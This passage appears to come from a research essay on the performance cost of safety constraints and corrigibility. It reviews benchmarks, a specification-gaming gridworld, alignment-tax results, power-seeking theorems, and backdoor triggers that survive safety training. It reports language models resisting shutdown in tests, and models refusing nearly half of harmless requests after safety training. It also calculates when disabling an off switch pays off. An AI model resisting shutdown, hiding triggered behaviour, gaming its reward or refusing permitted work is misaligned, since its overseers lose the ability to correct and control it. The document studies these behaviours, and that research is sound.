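Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with separate reward and cost signals, in 2019. Ji and colleagues released Safety-Gymnasium, now the most widely used benchmark of this kind, in 2023. Its goal tasks reward a robot for reaching a series of targets and add a cost when it enters hazards. Its running tasks reward the robot for moving forward and add a cost when it goes too fast.

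*CSPO* compares twelve constrained algorithms on nine of these tasks, with a cost limit of 25 per episode and five training runs each. The table shows results for four of the algorithms on two goal tasks and one running task. PID-Lagrangian is a version of PPO-Lagrangian that adjusts its penalty with a type of controller used in engineering.

| Algorithm | Point Goal: return | Cost | Car Goal: return | Cost | Ant running: return | Cost |
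|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 23.79 | 23.7 | 27.11 | 24.0 | 3,232 | 24.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 21.78 | 22.0 | 27.70 | 26.8 | 3,134 | 24.3 |
| CPO | 22.58 | 26.9 | 26.67 | 27.4 | 3,056 | 19.6 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 6.36 | 25.1 | 6.23 | 24.6 | 3,190 | 25.3 |

In Point Goal, PID-Lagrangian achieved 73 percent less return than CSPO at almost the same cost. The cost limit can't explain this difference, because CSPO stayed within it. PID-Lagrangian was among the best algorithms on the running task, so its settings may have been unsuitable for the goal tasks.

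The reward that a constrained agent loses therefore has two parts:

measured loss = performance cost + (best return within the limit − return the agent achieves)

Better training can reduce only the second part. Nobody knows the best return within the limit for these tasks, but it is at least as high as the return of any agent that meets the limit. A constrained algorithm that achieves a higher return therefore lowers the estimate of the performance cost, while an unconstrained algorithm that does so raises it.

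### Comparing with an unconstrained agent

*CSPO* has no unconstrained agent for comparison. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) includes one, in a faster benchmark with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, or 24 settings. Each agent trained for 500 million steps, again with a cost limit of 25. The two best algorithms overall were FOCOPS, which limits how far each update moves the policy, and P3O, which raises its penalty when the agent breaks the limit.

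| Algorithm | Settings within the limit | Settings where it earned the most of any safe agent |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 12% | 2 |
| PPO with cost subtracted from reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 |

Unconstrained PPO stayed within the limit in three settings and earned the most reward of any safe agent in two of them, which suggests that meeting the limit required no loss of reward in those two. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit most reliably, but another safe agent nearly always earned more, which means much of PPO-Lagrangian's caution was unnecessary.

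In one episode of Point Goal that Tomilin and colleagues illustrate, the unconstrained agent drove straight through hazards and reached 33 goals. A constrained agent went around most of the hazards and reached 31, 6 percent fewer. A single episode can't establish the average loss, but it shows that the loss can be small, because the robot can avoid a hazard and still reach its target. A speed limit, by contrast, restricts the behaviour that earns the reward. If reward were proportional to speed, a limit at half the robot's usual speed would halve the return under any algorithm.

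Ordinary training settings can affect reward more than the safety constraint does. PPO has a clipping parameter that limits how much the training objective can improve from changing an action's probability in one update. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered this parameter from 0.3 to 0.1, the reward of three constrained algorithms on a block-pushing task rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81. A researcher who used the original setting and compared the result with a well-tuned unconstrained agent would have blamed the safety constraint for a loss of about 50 points that the clipping parameter caused.

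Small differences between algorithms are also unreliable. Tomilin and colleagues found that with five training runs, the 95 percent confidence interval typically extends 22 percent either side of the average score. On the hardest tasks, it is still about 30 percent with twenty runs. Measuring a 6 percent performance loss would therefore take many more runs than most papers report, or tasks on which results vary less.

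### Higher returns from breaking the limit

Some constrained agents earn more reward because they exceed their cost limit. *SteinGate* (2026) reports that in tests, PPO-Lagrangian kept operating above the limit, while CPO achieved relatively high returns with costs close to or above it. Comparing such agents with an unconstrained one underestimates the reward lost by staying within the limit.

Gao and colleagues trace many violations to underestimated costs. An agent trying to reduce its cost picks the action with the lowest estimated cost, which is often one whose cost it has underestimated. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently either 8 or 12 with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates is 8 three times out of four, so it averages 9. Gao and colleagues compared estimated costs with actual costs over 1,000 episodes and found that both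 CPO and PID-Lagrangian consistently underestimated cost.

One method for correcting cost estimates stores unsafe states that the agent has visited and raises the estimated cost of similar states. On eight robot tasks, it reduced violations, with returns similar to or better than those of earlier methods. Adding a fixed amount to every cost estimate lowered returns, so the improvement did not come from making the agent more cautious overall.

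Stricter compliance can also lower the return. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) compares a new algorithm with an earlier one on the Car Goal task. The new algorithm had a violation rate of 0.48 percent, down from 6.56 percent, but its return was 7 percent lower, at 28.61 compared with 30.71. The two algorithms also learn in different ways, so stricter compliance may not explain the whole drop in return.

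Better algorithms are still recovering lost reward. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a new way of adjusting the penalty, using HASARD, a benchmark in which agents act from camera images. The agents met the average cost budget in all six settings, and in several they earned more reward at a lower cost than the human baseline.

### A constraint that improves the true reward

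In the robot tasks, researchers measure performance with the same reward they use for training. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, October 2026) separates the training reward from the performance measure. It places a robot in a 5 × 5 grid with four pieces of dirt and a bin. The proxy reward counts the cells that a sensor registers as clean, so the robot can increase it by covering dirt with a rug. The true reward counts only the dirt that reaches the bin.

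Osei first tested two hand-written policies on 20 layouts. The policy of covering dirt earned an average proxy reward of 24.0 and a true reward of 0. The policy of carrying dirt to the bin earned a proxy reward of 23.9 and a true reward of 3.6. In this world, a ban on covering dirt therefore lowers proxy reward by at most about 0.1 and allows true reward to rise by 3.6.

An agent trained on the proxy reward alone covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none. Another agent, which received a penalty of 2 for covering dirt or for still carrying dirt at the end, covered none and delivered two pieces. This raised the true reward from 0 to 2. Both agents earned a proxy reward of 23. The honest policy delivered 3.6 pieces on average, so the remaining shortfall probably came from incomplete learning.

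Besides the penalty, the constrained agent had 800 training episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. The improvement depended on these demonstrations. In an earlier version, new data gradually overwrote them, and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the unconstrained agent. The result comes from one layout and one final run of each agent.

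Osei proves that in this gridworld

gain in proxy reward = true reward + cost

because every piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has either reached the bin or triggered the penalty. If the robot gains 3 in proxy reward and the designer caps the cost at 1, it must have delivered at least two pieces. This works because the designer knew every way to fool the sensor. As with a cost signal for interference with shutdown, an exploit missing from the list would break the guarantee.

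### The safety tax on language models

For a language model, the safety tax is a before-and-after difference:

safety tax = general score before safety training − general score after it

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the "alignment tax" this way. The tax compares a model after safety training with the same model before it, whereas the performance cost compares the best policies with and without a constraint. The tax can be negative if the model improves during safety training, and it depends heavily on the training method.

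Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, report almost no tax. Their method, NSPO, restricts safety training to changes that should not affect general tasks. Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by a table of weights W. Niu and colleagues collect the inputs K that a layer receives on general tasks and allow only changes Δ for which ΔK = 0. The layer's output on those inputs then stays the same:

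(W + Δ)K = WK

Suppose a layer receives two numbers, and the second is always zero on general tasks. Training can change the weights that multiply the second number without affecting those tasks. If harmful requests make that number nonzero, the model can learn to respond to them differently.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion parameters. Safe RLHF is an earlier method that maximises reward subject to a safety constraint.

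| Test | Before | After Safe RLHF | After NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.71 | 70.77 | 71.74 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 74.80 | 44.63 | 75.05 |
| Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 94.35 | 57.02 | 94.33 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 24.07 | 21.84 | 24.05 |
| Harmful responses (HarmBench, lower is better) | 13.83 | 32.25 | 0.50 |

Safe RLHF lost 30 points in mathematics and made the model more likely to give harmful responses, so the loss was not a trade-off for greater safety. Niu and colleagues ran the earlier methods with their official scripts, which may have suited this model poorly.

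On Llama3-8B-Instruct, NSPO's largest loss was on AlpacaEval, where the score fell from 96.15 to 93.23. The other six general scores fell by less than one point or rose. The proof covers only inputs like those in the general data, which was 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code. It is also approximate, because real inputs rarely leave any direction completely unused. Using more examples protected general abilities better but made the models less safe, because safety training could then change them less.

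Sun, Zhang and colleagues found a larger loss of general ability with ordinary methods. They trained the same Qwen model on examples of safe answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 64.33 to 51.94. Removing the part of each update that conflicted with selected general abilities kept the score at 63.96. But this correction did not protect every ability. The model's MMLU score fell from 73.50 to 72.14 without the correction and to 70.64 with it.

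Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, a loss that tests of general ability can miss. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model to recognise and refuse harmful requests. Its average score in mathematics, coding and general knowledge barely changed, from 65.50 to 64.82, but it refused 47.67 percent of harmless requests in three tests of excessive caution, up from 4.67 percent. Further training on harmless requests reduced this to 22.33 percent, and the average safety score fell from 98.99 to 96.05.

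### What carries over to corrigibility

Corrigibility training could have similar side effects. An agent that learns to stop whenever it sees what looks like a shutdown request might abandon its task because of a fake one, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in most of the tests by Biyani and colleagues. Researchers would miss this if they measured performance only on tasks without such requests. The small performance losses from NSPO suggest that training can add a new behaviour without much damage to existing abilities, though nobody has shown this for accepting shutdown.

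The safety tax does not include the reward an agent loses when it stops. Suppose a coding agent completes 80 percent of its tasks, and corrigibility training lowers this to 79 percent when nobody intervenes. If operators stop 5 percent of tasks early, the agent completes about 75 percent overall. A test without shutdown requests would show a loss of one percentage point, but an agent that ignored every request would complete five points more than this one. The operators would have had good reason to stop some of those extra tasks.

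The robot results understate this loss for a similar reason. A robot that drives around a hazard can still reach its target, but an agent that accepts shutdown can't finish its task some other way. The loss of two goals out of 33 is therefore a poor guide to the loss in the warehouse, where accepting shutdown lowers the return by 44 percent. Rules about how an agent behaves while it keeps working, such as not disabling a monitor, are closer to hazard avoidance.

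The cost limits are also much looser than operators would want for shutdown. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, an average of 25 per episode could mean 25 unsafe steps in every episode, or 1,000 in one episode out of 40 and none in the others. Rare failures are also hard to find through direct testing. If an agent resists one shutdown request in 1,000, 500 independent requests have a 61 percent chance of revealing no failure.

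Safe behaviour may also transfer to new tasks less well than the ability to do them. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. They used a simulated quadcopter that had to avoid high-risk regions and a language model that managed customer records. The agents imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but imitated the safe teacher considerably worse on new ones. An agent could therefore comply fully in training with little loss of performance and still resist shutdown on an unfamiliar task, where its high return would come partly from violating the constraint.

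## Whether the cost grows with capability

In the button example, the target is always worth 10 and the detour always costs 1. A more capable agent might pursue more valuable targets, find easier ways to disable shutdown, or work for longer before its task ends. To see what each change does, let the target be worth R, let q be the probability of a shutdown request on the direct route, and let c be the reward the agent gives up to disable requests. Accepting shutdown then returns (1 − q)R on average, and disabling it returns R − c. The performance cost of full corrigibility is the difference between them:

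performance cost = qR − c

If qR is less than c, the agent takes the direct route even without the constraint, and the cost is zero. With q = 0.5 and c = 1, the formula gives these values:

| Value of the target (R) | Return from accepting shutdown | Return from disabling it | Performance cost | Share of the unconstrained return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 44% |
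| 100 | 50 | 99 | 49 | 49.5% |

The return lost to the constraint grows without limit as the target becomes more valuable, but its share of the unconstrained return levels off at q, the probability that operators stop the agent. For a very valuable target, an agent that is stopped half the time loses about half of its unconstrained return.

### Three meanings of capability

If capability means pursuing more valuable targets and q stays the same, each extra unit of value raises the cost by q. But a more capable agent might make fewer mistakes and give its operators fewer reasons to stop it, which would lower q. If q fell from 0.5 to 0.05 while R rose from 10 to 100, the cost would still be 4, and its share of the unconstrained return would fall from 44 to 4 percent. Operators might also stop an agent more readily when more is at stake, which would raise the cost.

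Making shutdown easier to avoid raises the performance cost only up to a limit. With R = 10, reducing c from 1 to 0 raises it from 4 to 5, the maximum for that R. Operators can raise c by protecting the off switch better. With R = 100, the performance cost disappears once disabling the switch takes at least 50 units of reward. The corrigible agent still returns 50 in that case, and the performance cost is zero only because the unconstrained agent can no longer do better.

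Longer horizons can raise even the share of reward that the agent loses. Suppose an agent works through n tasks worth 1 each. Each task carries a 1 percent chance of a shutdown request, and a shutdown ends the run. Disabling requests at the start again takes 1 from the agent's reward. A corrigible agent completes an average of 99(1 − 0.99ⁿ) tasks.

| Tasks in the run (n) | Return from accepting shutdown | Return from disabling it | Performance cost | Share of the unconstrained return |
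|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 62.8 | 99 | 36.2 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99.0 | 999 | 900 | 90% |

Because shutdown is permanent, the corrigible agent can never average more than 99 tasks, and its share of the possible return shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. If the operators restarted the agent after every stop, and each stop lost only the current task, the agent would complete 990 of 1,000 tasks and the performance cost would be 9, or less than 1 percent. For agents with long-running jobs, what happens after a shutdown may matter more than how often shutdowns occur.

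### How many goals favour avoiding shutdown

The formula gives the cost for a single goal, while power-seeking theorems concern how many possible goals would lead an agent to avoid shutdown. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves that in a range of MDPs, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent running and preserves its options.

The argument relies on symmetry. Suppose an agent can shut down or move to one of three other states, and it will stay wherever it goes. The four states carry rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in only six of the 24 possible orders, so the agent avoids shutdown under 75 percent of these reward functions. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, it would avoid shutdown under 99 percent.

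Turner extends the result from optimal agents to any "retargetable" decision procedure, meaning one that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing its parameters. Many useful training methods have this property. Turner also proves that when more power is at stake, a larger proportion of parameter settings lead to power-seeking.

These results treat goals as if they were drawn from all possible goals, but developers train agents towards particular ones. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only goals that fit the agent's training. In their example, the game CoinRun, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the end of the level during training, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the training equally well. An agent that has learned to reach the end ignores a coin placed elsewhere.

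In the theorem, a trained agent enters an unfamiliar state where it can shut down or carry on. Suppose its goal makes shutdown the best choice. Krakovna and Kramar swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can visit repeatedly. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once, so if it can revisit the other state often enough, the swapped goal makes carrying on the better choice. The swap doesn't change the rewards for states that the agent saw in training, so both goals fit the training equally well. If there are n states that the agent can revisit often enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead it to avoid shutdown.

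A state counts towards n if the agent's discounted number of visits to it can exceed 1. Suppose the agent first reaches a state on its third step and can then return every second step. Its discounted number of visits is

γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + … = γ² / (1 − γ²)

This exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.71. With a higher discount factor, more states count and the guaranteed share of goals rises. A longer horizon therefore makes an incentive to avoid shutdown more common, and it also increases the reward lost to shutdown in the example with n tasks.

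The theorem needs several strong assumptions. Rewards cannot be negative, since otherwise many visits to a state might be worse than one. The agent must be unable to return from the new state to any state it saw in training. It must also have learned a goal, and every goal that fits the training must be equally likely.

Thorstad rejects the last of these assumptions. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one, because it has learned what theft is. If the assumption held, the agent would be just as likely to have a goal that favours stealing the albino snake as one that favours walking away. Thorstad accepts that training may include too few shutdown requests for agents to learn how to respond to them. But that depends on how developers train agents, and they could add more requests.

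Even if all the assumptions held, the theorems would show only for how many goals avoiding shutdown is better, not how much return a corrigible agent loses. Suppose the rewards for shutdown and for three alternatives are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent forced to shut down then loses 0.30 in reward on average. If the rewards are between 0 and 0.01, the average loss falls to 0.003, but avoiding shutdown is still better for 75 percent of goals. Adding alternatives raises this share towards 100 percent, while the average loss for rewards between 0 and 1 levels off at 0.5.

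### When the agent pursues the wrong goal

Greater capability also increases how much true reward depends on corrigibility. In the earlier version of the button example where every request is warranted, an agent that disables shutdown does harm worth 20, and the operators gain 11 from corrigibility. If capability multiplies both the value of the target and the harm by ten, corrigibility reduces the agent's own reward by 49, but the operators gain 101. When only some requests are warranted, the share that must be warranted for the operators to gain from corrigibility rises slightly, from about 27 to 33 percent.

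Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that such harm becomes the usual result once an agent is capable enough. They study an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy reward based only on outcomes. In one example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and earns reward for preventing outages. Most outages happen because equipment protects itself by switching off when a sensor reading gets too high. The agent can reduce the number of outages by loosening the sensor limits, and it can edit the simulator that tests its code. Both changes make a serious blackout more likely.

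To define catastrophe, they compare two baselines. One is a policy chosen without any information, such as an untrained neural network, which is useless but mostly harmless. The other is a highly capable agent that maximises a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below some threshold between the two. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

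bits needed ≥ (1/p) × KL(t, b)

Here t is the threshold and b is the average true reward from pursuing an unrelated goal, plus half its standard deviation. KL(t, b) is the KL divergence between two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities t and b. The remaining term, p, is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. If p is small, the designer cannot just describe one safe outcome, because the agent probably couldn't achieve it and would need many alternatives.

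With t = 0.5, b = 0.01 and p = 10⁻⁹, the requirement is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. A developer could easily supply that much data. Marklund and colleagues expect real requirements to be far larger. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system.

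The main version of the theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. This assumption is open to the same objection as the albino snake example. In an extension, the agent can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. The requirement then depends on how easily the agent can reach each group. Marklund and colleagues argue that it would still be very large, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

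Limiting the agent can avoid the catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues add a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to the best uninformed policies. They prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, that however little information the designer can provide, some combination of proxy and optimisation level beats the uninformed baseline. The theorem does not give the right level, and it concerns weaker optimisation, not shutdown.

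A small example compares the two. An agent has 1,000 plans. 900 are harmless, with a true reward of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0. Another 99 are good, with a true reward of 0.9 and a proxy reward of 1. The last plan exploits a loophole, with a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 2. Under a KL penalty, the agent picks each plan with probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy reward), where λ is the optimisation pressure. In the fourth column, operators always stop the loophole plan, so its true reward becomes 0. In the last column, they change the goal beforehand so that this plan earns a proxy reward of 0.

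| Optimisation pressure (λ) | Proxy reward | True reward, no intervention | True reward, loophole plan stopped | True reward, goal corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 1.56 | −0.22 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 2.00 | −0.99 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

Optimisation helps up to a moderate level and does harm when it is strong, as in Goldilocks' Law. The benefit of accepting shutdown rises from 0.03 at λ = 2 to 0.99 at λ = 10, although the shutdowns at λ = 10 remove almost all of the agent's proxy reward. But shutdown only prevents harm. At high optimisation pressure the agent nearly always picks the loophole plan, so operators who can only stop it get almost nothing done. Accepting a new goal has a much larger benefit, because the agent then uses its full ability on good plans.

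The example assumes that the operators always recognise the loophole. If the agent becomes more reliable but the operators do not, the operators' mistakes matter more, because the more likely the agent is to be right, the lower the operator error rate at which deferring stops being worthwhile.

### The safety tax on larger models

Nobody has published a measurement of how the performance cost of accepting shutdown changes with model size. Early studies of the broader safety tax generally found that larger models fared better. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews these studies. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues found that large models lost little performance when a prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, although on one language test the loss did not depend on size. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues found that training on human feedback lowered the general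 scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion.

Canale measured something different, the amount of training needed to bring an unwanted behaviour below a fixed rate. The study models this amount, called the alignment burden, as a power of model size:

burden = a × N^α

N is the number of parameters, and a and α are constants that depend on the behaviour and the training method. Canale compares the burden with a computing budget that grows in proportion to N. As models grow, safety training's share of that budget falls if α is below 1 and rises if α is above 1. Canale registered the analyses publicly before examining the results, which prevents a researcher from picking the analysis with the most striking result.

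The first analysis used existing data on eight Pythia language models, ranging from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Researchers had trained them to detect spam even when an attacker altered the message to fool them. The computing power needed to hold the attacker's success rate to 10 percent grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. For the smallest model, this computing power was about 0.3 percent of the amount used in its original training, and for the largest it was 0.03 percent. The smaller models had gone through more rounds of training with weaker early attacks, which may have inflated the computing power they needed and made the exponent too low.

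For the second analysis, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, all with the same method. Each test question had two possible answers. One set of questions covered what Canale calls stated dispositions, meaning whether a model prefers answers that express a desire for power, survival or wealth, or a dislike of being corrected. Another covered false answers to factual questions, and a third covered sycophancy, in which a model agrees with whatever view the user has expressed.

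| Behaviour | Rate before training, smallest to largest model | Exponent of the computing burden | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 53% to 12% | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 |
| Risky stated dispositions | 37–48% at all sizes | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 |
| Sycophancy | 61% to 96% | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.05 |

An exponent of 0.48 means that correcting the largest model here, which is 144 times the size of the smallest, takes about 11 times as much computing power. Larger models need fewer examples, but each example takes more computing power. Sycophancy became much more common with size, but the computing power needed to correct it did not clearly grow faster than the budget, so how often a model misbehaves is a poor guide to how hard it is to correct.

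The advantage of size was weaker among the larger models. For stated dispositions, the exponent was 0.71 when Canale left out models below 3 billion parameters, and in a curved fit it was about 0.99 for the largest model. Canale shows why such a rise is likely if a behaviour has several causes with different exponents. Suppose the burden is 100N^0.5 + N^1.2, with N measured relative to the smallest model. The first term is larger for small models, so a researcher who tested only those would estimate an exponent near 0.5. Once models are more than about 720 times the size of the smallest, the second term is larger, and the exponent approaches 1.2 as they grow further.

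Canale repeated two of the tests on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The exponents were again below 1, at −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for stated dispositions. The second result depended on the smallest model. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.20, so the burden might have grown in proportion to the budget or faster.

These exponents describe training effort. Canale limited the loss of performance by counting a model as meeting the target only if its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed within two points of where it started. The smallest Qwen2.5 model met the target in just one of six runs on false answers and stated dispositions, because it lost general ability while learning the safer answers. That fits the early finding that the safety tax is highest for small models.

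Hidden behaviour was harder to remove. Canale trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to give a hostile reply whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size. When the training left the trigger out, the behaviour persisted after 4,096 examples in four of the five models. An agent that resisted shutdown only in rare circumstances might pose the same problem, because developers could train against the resistance efficiently only if they knew what triggered it.

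### Shutdown tests on large language models

Several groups have tested whether language models comply with shutdown. Thorstad discusses tests in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would lead to a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of attempts.

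When the prompt told the models to allow a shutdown, the rate of shutdown resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task lowered its rate to 67 percent, and telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered it to 2 percent. In a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, resistance disappeared in all three models tested once the prompt explained what the model should do to allow the shutdown. Much of the original resistance may therefore have come from conflicting instructions, since the models had a task to finish and no explicit order to put shutdown first.

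Biyani and colleagues tested newer models on a wider range of tasks. Besides the two software benchmarks, they used SWE-chat, a set of recorded conversations between developers and coding agents. The last column of the table comes from an earlier version in which models could not check for the operator's signature.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench 2, no signature check |
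|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.0% |

The non-compliance rates don't rise steadily with capability. In the tests by Schlatter and colleagues, the most capable models resisted most, but here Qwen, with only 27 billion parameters, had the highest rates on Terminal-Bench 2 and SWE-chat. Without the signature check, Fable 5's rate on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from zero to 23 percent. The wording of the request also mattered. Qwen failed to comply with 27 percent of Terminal-Bench requests that cited a production emergency, but only 2 percent of those that said the task had been cancelled.

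Some of the models' explanations for not complying concerned the task. In 14 percent of non-compliant responses on SWE-bench Verified, the explanation was that the work was nearly finished, and another 12 percent put the task ahead of the request. Non-compliance there rose from 0.3 percent for requests near the start of a task to 1.2 percent for those near the end, when an agent might have most to lose by stopping. But on Terminal-Bench 2, non-compliance was lowest near the end, and the most common explanation was that the request looked suspicious, which is unrelated to lost reward.

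These rates measure how inclined a model is to resist shutdown. The performance cost depends on how much higher the operators' task score could be if the agent were free to resist. Biyani and colleagues couldn't measure that difference because they recorded each model's response but blocked any further work on the task.

Suppose three coding agents each finish 90 percent of their tasks when nobody interrupts them, and operators ask each agent to stop early on 10 percent of its tasks. The agents differ only in how often they ignore these requests.

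| Requests ignored | Tasks finished | Tasks finished with full compliance | Performance cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.0% | 81% | 9 points |
| 11.7% | 82.1% | 81% | 9 points |
| 47.5% | 85.3% | 81% | 9 points |

The performance cost is the same for all three, because it is the difference in performance between an agent that ignores every request and one that accepts every request. The rate of non-compliance only determines how many of the 9 points an agent keeps by resisting. A more capable agent that finished 99 percent of its tasks would have a performance cost of 9.9 points, even if it never ignored a request.
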